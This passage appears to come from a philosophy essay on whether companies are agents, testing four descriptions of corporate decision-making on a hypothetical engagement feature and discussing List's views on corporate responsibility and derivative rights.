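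*What Kind of Thing is Artificial Intelligence?* (Slee, 2023) offers the third alternative, comparing a company to an ant colony. A colony farms, builds roads and fights wars, although no ant is in charge and the queen only lays eggs. Slee thinks that power in a large company is similarly spread among competing groups, and that most chief executives have little freedom to act and spend much of their time listening to important customers complain. He considers both colonies and companies to be agents, but doesn't think that either are conscious or have values.

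Slee supports this with the economist Mancur Olson's finding that a group's actions may not reflect its members' interests. Slee infers that successful groups act in their *own* interests, but this doesn't follow. A traffic jam isn't in any driver's interest, but that doesn't mean the jam has interests of its own. To show that a company acts in its own interests, one would need to find it protecting or restoring something when conditions change, as a colony does when it repairs its nest.

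### A profitable feature and a warning

A hypothetical platform rewards users for posting every day. One of its researchers warns that the rewards keep teenagers awake. The company keeps the feature, which brings in $200 million a year. All four descriptions can account for this decision, but they imply different things about what would have changed it.

| Description | Why the feature stays | What should get it removed |
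|---|---|---|
| An agent with its own goals | The company puts growth ahead of teenagers' sleep | Evidence that the feature harms long-term growth, whoever is in charge |
| Individuals with incentives | The managers who decide would lose their bonuses | Different bonuses, or personal liability for those managers |
| A bureaucracy | The review form asks about revenue and legal risk but not sleep | A question about sleep on the form, with bonuses unchanged |
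| A superorganism | Each team follows its own figures and nobody makes an overall decision | Different figures for many teams; a new chief executive would change little |

The company's interests and its managers' interests usually coincide, so the best test is a case in which they conflict. Suppose the feature will earn another $200 million, but the company's lawyers expect it to lead to $500 million in damages in five years. The managers' bonuses depend on this year's revenue, and they expect to leave within three years. The company would drop the feature if it pursued its own long-term profit, but would keep it if its managers pursued their own income.

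Observers should write down the company's supposed goal before they look at the result. Otherwise, someone who wrongly predicted that the company would drop a feature can say afterwards that it only ever wanted short-term revenue. If the goal can be changed to fit any outcome, describing the company as an agent doesn't help predict what it will do.

To test the bureaucratic description, the company could add sleep to the review form for half its products, chosen at random, and leave everyone's pay unchanged. If reviewers start removing features that harm sleep, the missing information was probably the problem, but if they fill in the new box and approve the features anyway, it probably wasn't. To test the superorganism description, an investigator would look for a meeting where someone who could have stopped the feature considered the warning. If there was one, the comparison with an ant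 colony fits this decision badly.

Different descriptions fit Facebook at different times. The points it gave to "meaningful" interactions in 2018 left out much of what people cared about, as Farrell and colleagues would expect of such a summary. But missing information can't explain why Facebook resisted a broader fix in 2020, since Zuckerberg knew about the proposal. That resistance fits a company that wants engagement or a founder who does. Google's launch of a new messaging app when it already had one looks more like the work of a colony, or of managers who each wanted their own product.

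The agent description seems most useful to outsiders who know little about a company's internal workings. Suppose a government bans rewards for daily posting. Someone who thinks of the company as wanting daily use will expect it to find another way to bring people back every day, perhaps new notifications. Someone using the theory of individual incentives would make the same prediction, but only if they knew that bonuses depend on daily use. A regulator who must write a rule without seeing the bonus plan can therefore get a good forecast from the agent description.

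People who want to change the company from inside will learn more from the rival explanations, such as whether to rewrite the bonuses, the form or each team's figures. These explanations are also partly compatible with the agent description, since bonuses and forms may be how a company comes to have a goal at all. But if someone who knew the bonuses and forms could predict everything the agent description predicts, then that description is only convenient, whereas List's argument requires it to be indispensable. Nobody seems to have shown that it is indispensable for platform companies.

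### Who takes the blame

Describing a company as an agent could let its executives escape blame, especially if they can add that nobody controls it. List gives three conditions for holding anyone responsible: they can make moral judgements and act on them, they have or can get the relevant information, and they control their choices. If Hillis were right that no individual can control a large company, its executives would have a partial excuse under the third condition. But executives who knowingly build something they can't control are still responsible for building it.

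List would blame companies as well as individuals because blame for individuals sometimes doesn't add up to enough. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the company sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List calls this a responsibility gap and thinks blaming the company itself could have closed it.

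He adds that wanting to close a gap isn't enough. We can't blame a hurricane for the damage it does, even when no person is to blame either. A company must meet the three conditions, and List thinks a well-organised one can if it has something like an ethics committee whose judgements affect what it does. Kuipers is more doubtful, because a company that can't feel guilt can't take responsibility in the way a person does. It may treat fines as a cost of doing business. List could answer that a large enough fine changes a company's conduct without any guilt, but such a fine would also change the conduct of a company that has no moral judgement.

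Blaming the company doesn't have to excuse anyone in it. List holds that people share responsibility for what a group agent does if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it, or designed the organisation that produced it. In the invented case, the manager who kept the feature carried out the decision. The directors who set the revenue target may have authorised it, and whoever left sleep off the review form helped to design the process. The researcher who gave the warning did none of these things. An investigator could use these criteria to identify the people who share responsibility with the company.

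List would go further and let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if they can show they are fit to be held responsible. They might also need enough money or insurance to pay for the harm they do. This second requirement matters because, as Kuipers notes, people can easily shield themselves with dummy companies. Such a company could own a dangerous product but be unable to pay damages.

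### When a company should have rights

If companies can have duties, it might seem fair to give them rights too. List distinguishes two kinds of rights. A non-derivative right, such as a person's right not to be tortured, exists because its holder matters for its own sake. A derivative right exists because it is useful to someone else. For example, a university can own buildings and sign contracts because it needs to do so to teach people, even if the university doesn't matter for its own sake.

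List thinks companies may have derivative rights when these serve the interests of people, and perhaps of other living creatures. He would not give them non-derivative rights, because he thinks those require phenomenal consciousness or at least the potential for it. One of his reasons for this condition is that if moral standing came from being good at planning and reasoning, a sufficiently capable company would deserve the same standing as a person, and a baby might deserve less. He allows that a company whose parts exchanged information as intensively as those of a mammal's cortex could become a candidate, but considers this very hypothetical.

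The distinction changes how one argues about real cases. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court gave companies broad rights to spend money on political speech. Kuipers objects that companies can use their wealth to influence voters, although they cannot vote themselves. Slee objects that talk of corporate speech suggests a speaker with a constant point of view, which a company lacks. By List's test, Kuipers's objection is the relevant one, because a company's right to spend money on elections depends on whether people are better off when it has that right, even if the company has a point of view.

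The same test applies to rights that platform companies might claim. Suppose Google asked a court to recognise a right to keep its ranking formula secret. Secrecy helps users if it stops spammers from exploiting the formula, but harms them if it prevents researchers from discovering that the results are biased. A judge could weigh these effects without asking whether Google has a private life to protect, and might let approved researchers see the formula while keeping it from spammers.
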